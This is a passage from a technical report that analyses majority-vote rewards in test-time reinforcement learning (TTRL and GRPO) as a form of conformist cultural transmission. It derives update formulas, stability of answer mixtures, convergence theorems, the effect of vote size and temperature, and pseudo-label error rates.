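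Subtracting the group average reverses these roles, since unanimous groups then have no effect. In a two-to-one split, the majority responses have an advantage of 1/3 each and the dissenter has −2/3, and the step in z is 2/9 toward the majority, whatever p is. Weighting by the chances of the two kinds of split gives

(2/9)[3p²(1 − p) − 3p(1 − p)²] = (2/3)p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is √2/3 in every split, so the factor becomes √2. The baseline and the normalisation change only the learning rate. GRPO gets a signal only when the sampled answers disagree. In this respect it is closer than REINFORCE to the cultural model, because Boyd and Richerson's coefficient also acts only when the role models disagree.

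With more than three votes, the splits have different standard deviations and the shapes of the curves separate. Yang and colleagues give the GRPO formula for any odd number of votes k. If C of the k responses give A, then

change in p = p(1 − p) × average of [±√(C(k − C))/k]

with a plus sign when A wins the vote and a minus sign when B does. For k = 3, this reduces to √2p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), in agreement with Ding. The formula leaves out GRPO's clipping, which limits the size of an update, but Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has no first-order effect on the average when steps are small.

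Yang and colleagues also prove that the more common answer gains for every odd k ≥ 3. They pair each vote that A wins with the vote that B wins by the same margin, such as 4–1 with 1–4. The two results have equal and opposite effects, but A's win is more likely when A's probability is above one half, so A gains on average from every pair.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, draw a more alarming conclusion from the same advantages. They argue that as agreement grows, supporters of the majority receive almost no signal while the penalty for each dissenter grows without limit, which suppresses exploration. In practice, the size of the group limits the penalty. With 32 responses, the largest possible penalty is an advantage of −5.6, which a lone dissenter receives.

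The total push also falls as agreement grows, because the share of dissenters shrinks faster than the penalty on each one rises. The push is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the winning answer's share of the group, so it drops from 0.5 for an even split to 0.17 with one dissenter in 32. The average drift still leads to a single answer, as Chen and colleagues argue, but it slows as agreement grows.

### Five votes

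With five votes, the copying and replicator updates no longer agree. The copying result follows from the three-vote one by asking when two additional responses would change the winner. They can do so only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. This turns a win for B into a win for A with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p², and a win for A into a win for B with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p)². The net gain for A is 3p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1). Adding it to the three-vote change gives

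copying: p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)[1 + 3p(1 − p)]

Adding one more voter would have made no difference. Yang and colleagues note that a vote with an even number of responses and random tie-breaking is correct exactly as often as a vote with one fewer response.

For the replicator update, a response with A earns the reward if at least two of the other four responses also give A, and likewise for B. The gap in expected reward is therefore the chance that three or four of the other responses give A, minus the chance that three or four give B:

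r(A) − r(B) = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³ = (2p − 1)[1 + 2p(1 − p)]

Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives

replicator: change in p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)[1 + 2p(1 − p)]

The difference comes from what happens to responses that lose the vote. Let L(A) be the chance that a response with A loses, and L(B) the chance that a response with B does. Under copying, every losing response switches to the winner, so A gains (1 − p)L(B) and loses pL(A). Under the replicator update, the change is p(1 − p)[L(B) − L(A)]. With three votes, the smallest possible number, L(A) is (1 − p)² and L(B) is p², and both rules change p by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), a coincidence specific to that vote size.

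The five-vote replicator update is still a case of Boyd and Richerson's general model, with D(4) = 1 and D(3) = 1.5. The corresponding learner always follows a four-to-one majority but follows a three-to-two majority only 90% of the time. Under copying, D(3) is 2 and the learner follows every majority.

The table shows how many percentage points A moves from 60% in one step. The step size is 1, and the gradient rows use the small-step formulas.

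| Update | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Replicator | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Softmax gradient, raw rewards | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Softmax gradient, GRPO | 1.6 | 3.1 |

More votes strengthen every update at this frequency, and GRPO's update grows by the largest proportion. For five votes, the general result of Yang and colleagues gives the GRPO update as 2p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)[1 + (√6 − 1)p(1 − p)].

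### How quickly a rare answer disappears

The updates differ most once an answer has become rare. If its frequency is e, then under copying with three votes it must come up at least twice to win, so its next frequency is about 3e². An answer at 1% falls to about 0.00003% in two steps. With five votes it must come up at least three times, so its next frequency is about 10e³. Both declines are faster than exponential because the answer keeps a smaller fraction of its frequency at every step.

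Under the replicator update with small steps, a rare answer with frequency e shrinks at a rate of about e, so it decays exponentially. A response with the common answer almost always earns the reward and a response with the rare one almost never does, so the reward gap is close to 1 however many responses vote. The cultural model also gives exponential decay when conformity is incomplete, because a rare variant then keeps a fraction 1 − D of its frequency in each generation. This fraction is zero only at D = 1, where the three-vote replicator step becomes the copying update and the rare variant's frequency drops to the much smaller 3e².

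Under the softmax gradient, the rare answer's frequency e falls at a rate of only about e². This is because GRPO can lower the answer's logit only when the answer is sampled, and a change in the logit changes the probability by about e times as much. The frequency therefore falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as long as reaching 1% did, and each further tenfold drop takes about ten times as long as the one before.

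For three votes and an answer that starts at 40%, the formulas give these times:

| Update | Below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (steps) | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Replicator (steps × learning rate) | 6.4 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Softmax gradient, raw rewards (steps × learning rate) | 122 | 1,032 | 10,041 |

GRPO shortens the times in the last row by a factor of √2 but doesn't change the pattern. When the losing answer has a frequency of 0.1%, about 99.7% of groups of three are unanimous, so they have no effect under GRPO. A model can therefore seem to have settled on one answer and still produce the other in one response out of a thousand, long after copying would have removed it.

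Rad and colleagues found a faster decline, as 1/t², for GRPO with a perfect answer key. Their calculation divides by the true standard deviation of the reward, which shrinks as the model improves, so the steps get larger. This is a good approximation when a group usually contains several dissenters. Once most groups contain none, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a rate of about √(k − 1) × e², and the decline returns to 1/t. With 64 responses in a group, this change should happen when the rare answer's frequency is roughly 1 in 64.

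### Is the reward a transmission rule?

In cultural evolution, a transmission rule determines a variant's next frequency from its current one. The majority reward alone can't do this, because it determines only which answer has the higher expected reward, and so the direction in which p moves. The optimiser determines how far p moves. "Conformist transmission" is therefore an accurate name for the reward together with an update. Two developers who use the same reward can have different transmission rules, one that eliminates a minority answer in seven steps and another that never fully eliminates it.

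The gradient update also turns out to fit Boyd and Richerson's model, but with five role models instead of three. With D(4) = 0 and D(3) = 0.5, their formula becomes

p′ = p + p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

which is the three-vote gradient update with a learning rate of 1. The matching learner adopts the majority variant 70% of the time after a three-to-two split, where plain copying would give 60%. After a four-to-one split, the learner copies without any bias. Gradient training thus resembles a population that conforms only when opinion is closely divided, which is why rare answers last so long. At a learning rate of 0.1, even the close split produces only a small bias, from 60% to 61%.

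Some machine-learning researchers instead use the language of natural selection. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to it, and the subtitle of *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes the majority as driving selection. In biology, selection means that some variants leave more copies than others, while biased transmission means that learners prefer some variants when they copy. With three votes, both descriptions lead to the same equation, so one could not use average answer frequencies to distinguish them.

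The comparison with selection can still mislead, because fitness usually suggests some merit in the variant itself. A reward based on an answer key fits that meaning, since it depends on whether the answer is correct. Under a majority reward, r(A) depends only on p, and B would receive the same reward at the same frequency.

Selection also needs variation. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* tracked the majority answer among 16 responses to each AIME 2025 problem. Under TTRL, its accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, while it kept rising under a method that also rewarded novel responses. One possible reason is that every update in the formulas contains the factor p, so an answer the model never gives stays at zero, as a missing variant does in the cultural model.

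## Which answer mixtures are stable

The conformist cubic, p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), has equilibria at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 for every strength of conformity D, because the change in p is zero only when p, 1 − p or 2p − 1 is zero.

### Two answers

The slope of the curve at an equilibrium shows whether it is stable. If p starts a small distance e from the equilibrium, its distance after one step is about e times the slope, so the disturbance shrinks when the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows when it is outside that range. The cubic's slope is 1 − D at both ends and 1 + D/2 in the middle, so both single-answer states are stable and the even split is unstable for any D between 0 and 1.

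The table compares the earlier trajectories from 60% and 40% with one that starts much closer to the tie. All three follow the copying update with three votes (D = 1).

| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.612 |
| 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |

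If δ is the lead over one half, the update becomes

δ′ = 1.5δ − 2δ³

A small lead grows by half at each step, and the δ³ term matters only once the lead is large. An answer that starts at 60% passes 99% after 6 steps, and one that starts at 51% needs 12. Making the initial lead ten times smaller adds about six steps, because 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4.

The slope test covers only small disturbances, but the shape of the curve determines what happens after larger ones. The curve never slopes downward, so a trajectory that starts above one half cannot jump below it. Each step also raises p. Since p cannot exceed 1, it must converge to an equilibrium, and the only one above one half is 1.

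For the softmax gradient update, the change in p is ηp²(1 − p)²(2p − 1). The slope test is inconclusive at p = 0 and p = 1, where the slope of the update is exactly 1. Both ends are still stable, because p falls everywhere between 0 and one half and rises everywhere between one half and 1. The equilibria and basins are therefore the same as before. At p = one half, the slope is 1 + η/8, compared with 1 + η/2 for the replicator update, so a small lead takes about four times as long to double.

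### Three or more answers

With more than two answers, three votes can all differ, and chance then decides the winner. Computer scientists have studied this three-vote rule as a way for networked machines to agree on one value. *Simple Dynamics for Plurality Consensus* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version in which each machine looks at three random machines and adopts the majority value, or the first value it saw if all three differ.

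Answer i can win such a vote in three ways. All three samples give i, or exactly two do, or the first gives i and the other two give two different answers, neither of them i. Adding up the probabilities gives

p(i)′ = p(i)³ + 3p(i)²[1 − p(i)] + p(i)[1 − S − 2p(i)(1 − p(i))]

where S is again the sum of the squared frequencies. This simplifies to

p(i)′ = p(i) + p(i)[p(i) − S]

which is Denton and colleagues' formula for several variants with D = 1. The copying update with three votes is therefore a standard procedure in distributed computing as well as a model of conformity.

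S is the chance that two sampled responses agree. It is also an average of the answers' frequencies in which common answers count for more. An answer becomes more common if its frequency is above S and less common if it is below. S is never higher than the frequency of the most common answer or lower than that of the rarest.

At an equilibrium, every surviving answer has frequency S, so these answers are all equally common. With three possible answers, there are seven equilibria: three with a single answer, three with two answers at 50% each, and one with all three at a third. With ten possible answers, there are 1,023.

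Only the single-answer states are stable when D is positive. Near such a state, S is close to 1, so a rare answer keeps a fraction 1 − D of its frequency at each step. Near an even split among m answers, S is close to 1/m, so a rare answer outside the split keeps a fraction 1 − D/m. The split is still unstable, because if one of the tied answers gets slightly ahead, its lead grows by a factor of 1 + D/m at each step.

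Ties among many answers break slowly. In a ten-way tie at full conformity, a small lead grows by 10% per step and takes about seven steps to double. Becchetti and colleagues prove a related limit for their networks. When many values start almost equally common, the time the leader needs to double its share grows at least in proportion to the number of values.

### The most common answer wins

Denton and colleagues proved in 2022 that, with three role models and D between 0 and 1, the variant that is most common at the start always reaches fixation, however small its lead. If several variants tie for first, they end up with equal shares and all the others disappear.

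In their fertiliser example, a small change is enough to break a tie. Suppose half of all farmers use fertiliser A and half use B, and a few then switch to a new product, C. Conformity eliminates C in any case. If C took slightly more users from B than from A, A takes over the whole population. A and B return to 50% each only if C took equally from both.

With two answers, a single point separates the basins of attraction. With more, the boundary consists of all the mixtures in which two or more answers tie for first place. The strength of conformity does not move this boundary, because a rule that treats all answers alike changes the shares of tied answers equally.

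An answer can gain share at first and eventually lose, for example when three answers start at 40%, 35% and 25%, again with three votes and full conformity.

| Step | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 35.2% | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 35.1% | 19.8% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 49.0% | 34.6% | 16.4% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 54.0% | 33.2% | 12.8% | 41.8% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% | 54.3% |
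| 8 | 89.5% | 9.4% | 1.1% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.5% |

B starts just above S, so it gains a little in the first step while C loses share. A's growth then raises S above B, and B declines. This temporary rise is larger when A and B start closer together. If the three answers start at 40%, 39% and 21%, B rises for five steps and reaches 44% before it begins to fall. The correct answer can therefore become more common early in training and still lose, so its rank is a better guide to the outcome than its early growth.

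The same result means that a correct answer can win without a majority, whatever the total error rate, if it starts out more common than each wrong answer. Suppose it starts at 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. S is 16%, so the correct answer grows to 34% in one step, passes 50% at the fourth step and 99% at the eighth. But if one of the wrong answers started at 31%, the correct answer would disappear.

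### The limiting case of a strict majority rule

Denton and colleagues require D to be less than 1, so a learner who sees two role models with A and one with B must have a nonzero chance of adopting B. A learner who always copies the majority has D = 1, so their proofs do not formally cover the majority vote that determines a majority reward.

Their conclusions nevertheless carry over. The equilibria are the same, because the formula is the same. At the single-answer states the slope 1 − D drops to zero, which makes them more stable. The remaining question is whether one answer could overtake another, and subtracting the formula for answer j from the formula for answer i settles it:

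p(i)′ − p(j)′ = [p(i) − p(j)] × [1 + D(p(i) + p(j) − S)]

S is below 1 whenever more than one answer remains, so the second bracket is positive even at D = 1. The difference between two answers therefore never changes sign.

Becchetti and colleagues, working in distributed computing, prove that the leader's expected margin over every other value grows at each step by a factor of at least 1 + p(1 − p), where p is the leader's frequency. In the example above, A's margin over B grows from 5 points to 7 in the first step, and the guaranteed minimum is 6.2. *Tight Analysis for the 3-Majority Consensus Dynamics* (2017) shows that if one value leads another by a margin g, the ratio between them grows by a factor of at least 1 + g/2. Since the leader's margin never shrinks, this ratio grows at least exponentially, and every rival's frequency tends to zero.

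### Why majority rewards do not cause cycles

In 2020, Denton and colleagues found cycles and chaos under strong anticonformity. If learners prefer rare variants strongly enough, a rare variant overshoots and becomes common, and learners then turn against it. This raises the question of whether training could behave the same way.

Two variants can oscillate instead of settling if each learner observes five role models and adopts the minority variant, except when all five agree and the learner has to follow them. The curve relating a variant's current frequency to its next one has a slope of −1.25 at 50%, so a small deviation from 50% switches sides and grows slightly at each step. A variant that starts at 60% falls to 38%, rises to 63%, and eventually alternates between about 34% and 66%. The slope at 50% cannot fall below zero with three role models or below −0.5 with four, so under the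 minority rule two variants then settle at 50% each.

Chaos requires more role models. Denton and colleagues simulated three variants with 15 role models. At one level of anticonformity, two variants swapped frequencies of about 26% and 41% every generation while the third stayed at 33%. With anticonformity almost at its limit, the frequencies fluctuated chaotically.

A majority vote rules out this kind of overshooting. With two answers, making one more common never lowers its chance of winning, so the copying curve never slopes downward. The reward-based updates raise the leader's logit relative to its rival's, which moves the model away from the tie and never across it. Even a very large learning rate only brings the leader close to 100% sooner, because softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

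For the same reason, a majority reward cannot maintain a stable mixture. Denton and colleagues did find stable mixtures with four role models and three variants, but only for learners who resist large majorities. In their example, a learner adopts the leading variant with probability 72.5% after seeing a 2–1–1 split, above its 50% share of the sample, but with probability 67.5% after a 3–1 split, below its 75% share. With these probabilities, two variants coexist at 50% each and the third disappears. A majority vote picks the leading variant every time after either split.

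### Convergence theorems for majority rewards

For more than two answers, the results so far assume three votes, while TTRL uses 64. Denton and colleagues have a convergence theorem for any number of role models, but it doesn't cover majority votes with many voters because it applies to the scheme described earlier, in which all variants with above-average support share a boost. If six role models split 3–2–1, the group of two is exactly average in size, so the scheme leaves its variant with a one-third chance of adoption, whereas a majority vote would leave it with none.

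Machine-learning researchers have proved convergence for majority rewards directly. *PowerFlow*, *Co-RL* and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) all conclude, under different simplifications, that the initially favoured answer ends up with probability 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues call this outcome "model collapse".

| Source | Answers | Update | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
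| *PowerFlow* | Any finite number, with one clear leader | Exact maximisation of expected reward, with a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy | Sampling noise; a fixed reference policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any number | Small gradient steps, with a separate logit for each answer | Sampling noise; any sizeable KL penalty |
| Yang and colleagues | Two: the correct answer and everything else | Average GRPO step in continuous time, with an odd number of votes | Sampling noise; differences among wrong answers; clipping and KL penalties |

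The theorem in *PowerFlow* places the fewest restrictions on the vote, allowing any number of answers and any vote size from two upward. Its proof compares each vote with one in which the counts of two answers are swapped. Suppose A makes up 40% of the model's responses and B 35%, and B wins a vote of ten with five responses against three for A and two for C. Swapping the counts of A and B gives a result that A wins and that is (0.40/0.35)², or about 1.31, times as likely. Every vote that B wins outright has a more likely counterpart that A wins, so A wins more often and has the higher expected reward.

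Each update then raises log(p(A)/p(B)) by the difference in expected reward between A and B, divided by the penalty strength β. That difference cannot shrink to zero while B's share relative to A stays fixed, so the ratio p(A)/p(B) grows without limit and A reaches fixation.

In *PowerFlow*, the reward for an answer is its chance of winning the vote. This fits a response that isn't counted in the vote, but TTRL rewards the same responses it counts. With three votes and A at 60%, the gap in expected reward is 29.6 points for a response that isn't counted, compared with the 20 points calculated earlier for one that is. The more common answer has the higher reward either way, so the difference affects how fast the mixture converges but not which answer it converges toward.

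For the same kind of update, He et al. show that convergence is geometric, with a factor of e^(−1/β) per step, if the leading answer never changes and its probability rises at every step. This rate assumes a reward of 1 for the leader and 0 for every other answer. It overstates the speed of convergence early in training, when other answers also win some votes. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37, but if A starts at 60% and receives the three-vote rewards from *PowerFlow*, the odds against A fall only to 0.74 of their initial value in the first step.

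The proof by Zhang and colleagues has a larger gap. Their proposition is about the model's most likely answer, but the proof assumes that this answer wins every vote. With three votes and answer probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the most likely answer wins only 42% of the time, so most steps reward a different answer. Using more votes makes this less frequent but does not rule it out.

They also conclude that the leader's log-probability must reach zero, which is correct under their assumptions. But their argument, that it keeps rising and cannot exceed zero, does not prove this, because a rising quantity can level off below its upper limit. That cannot happen here because if the leader's probability levelled off below 1, each gradient step would still add at least some fixed amount to its log-probability.

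Yang and colleagues come closest to the algorithm that developers use, since they analyse GRPO's normalised advantages. However, they treat all wrong answers as one, which puts their threshold for the correct answer at 50%. They would therefore predict failure in the example where the correct answer starts at 30% and seven wrong answers start at 10% each. The 50% threshold is right for questions with only one plausible wrong answer, but too pessimistic when errors are spread across several answers.

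None of these theorems covers averaged gradient training with many distinct answers, but the swap argument extends to that case. With raw rewards and a separate logit for each answer, the average step changes the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) in proportion to

p(A)[r(A) − average reward] − p(B)[r(B) − average reward]

If A is the most common answer, it has the highest expected reward, so the first term is positive. The second term is either negative or smaller than the first, because B is less common and has a lower reward. A's lead over every other answer therefore grows, and A still takes over.

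Under the gradient update, an answer with almost no chance of reward loses log-probability in proportion to its own frequency. The more common of two such answers therefore declines faster, which narrows the ratio between them, whereas copying widens it.

In real training, a run of lucky votes can move the runner-up ahead of the leading answer when the two are nearly tied. The theorem in *PowerFlow* explicitly excludes this case. The theorem's penalty measures distance from the previous policy, so it slows each step but never pulls the model back. GRPO's optional penalty can pull it back because it measures distance from a fixed reference model. Zhang and colleagues include this kind of penalty in their objective but assume that it is small, and they set its coefficient to 0.0001 in their experiments. A stronger penalty can change the outcome. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference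 and exact optimisation, the distribution stops changing after the first update, before the other answers have disappeared.

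## How the number of samples sets conformity strength

An answer sampled 60% of the time wins 64.8% of three-response votes and 68.3% of five-response votes. Adding more responses raises its chance of winning further and makes the S-shaped curve steeper, much as a larger conformity exponent does.

### The curve for any vote size

For odd k, answer A wins if more than half of the k responses give it, which has probability

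V_k(p) = [sum over j from (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)]

*Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) uses this formula for the chance that most members of a group have chosen the better of two technologies. Yang and colleagues use it for the chance that a model's majority answer is correct. Under the copying update, V_k(p) is also A's frequency at the next step.

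To find the slope at one half, suppose that p rises slightly, so that each response becomes a little more likely to give A. Changing one response from B to A changes the winner only if the other k − 1 responses split evenly. When p is one half, an even split has probability C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)/2^(k − 1). Any of the k responses could be the deciding one, so the slope is

V_k′(1/2) = k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) / 2^(k − 1)

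Yang and colleagues derive twice this quantity in one of their proofs. For large k, the quantity itself is close to √(2k/π), because the number of responses grows in proportion to k while the chance of an even split shrinks only as 1/√k.

The exponent curve p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a) has slope a at one half, so setting the two slopes equal gives each vote size its own conformity exponent. We derived this match for this report. The last two columns of the table apply the copying update.

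| Votes (k) | Slope, or exponent a | √(2k/π) | 60% moves to | Steps from 51% to above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 64.8% | 12 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 68.3% | 8 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.39 | 73.3% | 6 |
| 15 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 78.7% | 4 |
| 31 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 87.2% | 4 |
| 63 | 6.36 | 6.33 | 94.6% | 3 |

With five votes, the exponent is close to 2, which Kunst and Mesoudi call moderately strong. With 63 votes, it is more than 6. Doubling the exponent takes about four times as many votes.

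The two curves also agree well away from one half, as the next table shows for three vote sizes and their matching exponents.

| Frequency now | 5 votes | a = 1.88 | 15 votes | a = 3.14 | 63 votes | a = 6.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 83.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
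| 80% | 94.2% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The curves differ by less than two percentage points at every frequency, but the relative difference becomes very large for rare answers. A rare answer needs at least eight of 15 votes to win, so its next frequency is roughly proportional to the eighth power of its current one, whereas the matching exponent is only 3.14. Fifteen votes reduce an answer's frequency from 10% to 0.003%, while the exponent curve reduces it to 0.1%. The exponent curve approximates voting well when both answers are common, but it greatly underestimates how fast copying removes a rare one.

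### Why one coefficient is no longer enough

The slope of Boyd and Richerson's cubic at one half is 1 + D/2, so matching the slope of a five-vote majority would require D = 1.75. A learner who saw two role models with A and one with B would then have to adopt A with probability 1.25, which is impossible.

The general model can express larger votes because it has a separate coefficient, D, for each size of majority. A vote of five samples needs two coefficients, D = 1 for a four-to-one split and D = 2 for a three-to-two split. A vote of 63 needs 31 coefficients, ranging from D = 1 for a lone dissenter to D = 31 for the closest split.

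A single D can still cover every sample if its effect shrinks as the majority grows, which meets the objection that Denton and colleagues raised. In Efferson and colleagues' model, a learner who sees i of N people with a variant adopts it with probability

i(1 − D)/N + D if these i people are a majority

i(1 − D)/N if they are a minority

This is what a learner does who follows the majority with probability D and otherwise copies one person at random. If the learner draws role models at random from a large population, the next frequency is

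p′ = (1 − D)p + D × V_N(p)

With three role models this is the familiar cubic, and with D = 1 it is the copying update for any vote size.

Increasing either the number of role models or the coefficient D makes the curve steeper in the middle, but the two have different effects elsewhere. With 63 role models and D = 0.5, the slope at one half is 3.68, almost the same as for a full majority vote of 21. But a variant at 90% rises only to 95% with the 63 role models, because half of the learners still copy at random, while the vote of 21 raises it to almost 100%.

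### Very small, even and very large votes

A majority vote over one sample is neutral, since V_1(p) = p. The response always matches the majority answer and earns the reward, so subtracting the baseline leaves no learning signal.

With two votes and a coin toss to settle ties, the copying update is also neutral. A wins with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, where p² is the probability that both responses give A and p(1 − p) is the probability that they split and A wins the toss.

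If training uses rewards, the effect of two votes depends on the baseline. A response with A earns the reward with probability p + (1 − p)/2, and a response with B earns it with probability (1 − p) + p/2. The difference is (2p − 1)/2, so raw rewards favour the more common answer at half the strength of three votes. Subtracting the group average removes this bias, because a unanimous pair then has no effect and a split pair is equally likely to push towards either answer. A baseline leaves the average step unchanged only if it does not depend on the response being weighted, but here each response helps to choose the winner and so changes the group's average reward.

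For copying, a vote among an even number of responses is equivalent to a vote among the next smaller odd number, because the extra response matters only if it turns a one-vote lead into a tie. The tie is equally likely to come from a lead for A as from a lead for B, and the coin toss then reverses half of the results in each case, so the changes cancel. TTRL's 64 votes therefore correspond to the table's row for 63, and the 32 votes of self-rewarded training correspond to the row for 31.

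Under GRPO, even and odd numbers of votes have different effects. Yang and colleagues' formula gives curves of the same shape for three and four votes, but the average step is about 22% larger with four. Ties contribute nothing on average. A three-to-one split gives a slightly weaker push than a two-to-one split but favours the more common answer more reliably. If 60% of samples give answer A and the rest give B, a three-to-one split favours A 2.25 times as often as B, compared with 1.5 times for a two-to-one split.

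As k grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, and any answer with a probability above one half always wins the majority vote. Getting close to that limit takes many samples if the answers are almost equally likely. An answer with a probability of 51% needs about 13,500 samples to win 99% of the time.

When there are more than two answers, the margin between the top two matters most. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, treat the vote as an estimate of the model's most probable answer and give a rule for when to stop sampling. The expected number of samples is roughly

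2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × log(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers and ε is the accepted risk of error. At a risk of 1%, a lead of 40% to 20% takes about 140 samples, and a lead of 30% to 25% takes about 2,000. By this standard, 64 votes leave considerable doubt about which answer leads on many questions.

### What more votes leave unchanged

For every odd k of at least 3, the two-answer curve passes through 0, one half and 1. Its slope at frequency p is k × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((k − 1)/2), which rises until one half and falls afterwards, so the curve crosses the diagonal nowhere else. An answer at 49% therefore tends toward zero and one at 51% toward fixation, whether the vote uses 3 responses or 63. A developer cannot stop a minority answer from declining by sampling more responses.

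With several answers, the number of votes can change how the answers' shares move before the most common one takes over. In the earlier example with answers at 40%, 35% and 25%, the runner-up's share rose slightly with three votes before it declined. With 64 votes, the runner-up wins only about 31% of the time, so its share falls from the start.

The exponents in the table apply to questions with two answers. When responses are widely scattered, only some of the votes go to the most common answers. Zuo and colleagues found that, for the base model they examined on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all predictions, or about 11 votes out of 64. If the second most common answer had 10%, the two would share about 17 votes. Choosing between them would then resemble a two-answer vote with about 17 samples, which has an exponent near 3.3 instead of 6.36.

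### Learning rate, temperature and training group

The exponents also assume the copying update, whereas actual training takes small steps based on rewards. For a response that counts in its own vote, the gap in expected reward between A and B has a simple form for odd k:

r(A) − r(B) = 2V_(k−2)(p) − 1

This follows from how the other k − 1 responses split. If they split evenly, the remaining response decides the vote and earns the reward whichever answer it gives, so these cases cancel out of the gap. Otherwise one answer leads by at least two, and the remaining response cannot change the result. The gap is therefore the chance that most of the others are A minus the chance that most are B. This difference is the same for an even number of responses as for the next smaller odd number, so the k − 1 responses act like k − 2.

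This formula reproduces the earlier gaps for three and five votes. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the replicator update can never move A by more than ηp(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. When p = 60% and η = 1, this limit is 24 percentage points. Five votes move A by 7.1 points and 65 votes move it by 21.4, so using more than 65 votes could add at most 2.6 points.

When steps are small, doubling the learning rate doubles the movement at every answer frequency, while adding samples to the vote increases it mainly near a tie. For example, an answer that the model gives 80% of the time already wins 99.6% of 15-sample votes, so a larger vote hardly changes its expected reward.

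A small learning rate also makes a single training step far less conformist than the table suggests. With 65 votes and η = 0.01, the replicator curve has a slope of only 1.03 at one half. About 59 such steps enlarge a small lead as much as one copying step with 63 votes does.

The sampler divides the logits by the sampling temperature T before applying softmax, so a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely. For two single-token answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, as a conformity exponent would. Zuo and colleagues sample most of their models at 0.6, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.67 and raises an answer's probability from 60% to 66%. But the temperature changes only the distribution from which the votes are drawn at each step. It does not itself update the model, so its effect does not build up the way repeated conformist learning does.

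Unlike the vote size, temperature can also change which answer leads. Suppose the first token of a response selects one of four lines of reasoning. One has a probability of 40% and ends in A, and the other three have 20% each and end in B. At a temperature of 1, B leads by 60% to 40%. At 0.6, the most likely line becomes more probable, and A leads by about 51% to 49%. The frequencies that enter V_k must therefore come from the temperature used for the vote.

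Zuo and colleagues found that temperature could determine whether training worked. In failed runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the model's outputs stayed widely spread throughout training. They favour a temperature of 1.0 over 0.6 for difficult benchmarks because it encourages more exploration. A higher temperature thus weakens a common answer's initial lead, but they consider the added variety worthwhile.

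The number of responses used for training does not affect which answer wins the vote. Training on fewer makes each step noisier and, under GRPO, makes unanimous groups more common. An answer with a frequency of 1% appears at least once in 27.5% of groups of 32, compared with 7.7% of groups of eight. Smaller groups therefore more often give GRPO no signal about a rare answer, even with the same number of votes.

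### Two sources of error in a vote

More votes make the winner more predictable, which improves the labels only if the model's most probable answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes population-majority bias, where the most probable answer under the model's full distribution is wrong, from finite-rollout variation, where the sampled vote picks a different answer from the most probable one.

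For a question with two answers, let B be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the chance that the sample picks the other answer. The chance of a wrong label is

B + (1 − 2B)v

If the most probable answer is right, the chance of error is v, and sampling luck is the only source of error. If that answer is wrong, the chance of error is 1 − v, because only an unrepresentative sample can produce the correct label.

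Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that v is at most exp(−2kg²), where g is the distance of the correct answer's probability from one half. For a correct answer with probability 60% and k = 63 votes, this bound is 28%. The exact value is only 5.4%, calculated from the conformist curve as v = 1 − V_k(p), where p is the leading answer's probability. The bound correctly falls exponentially with k, but in this case it is about five times too high.

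| Votes | Wrong labels if the correct answer has 60% | Wrong labels if it has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| 31 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 63 | 5.4% | 94.6% |

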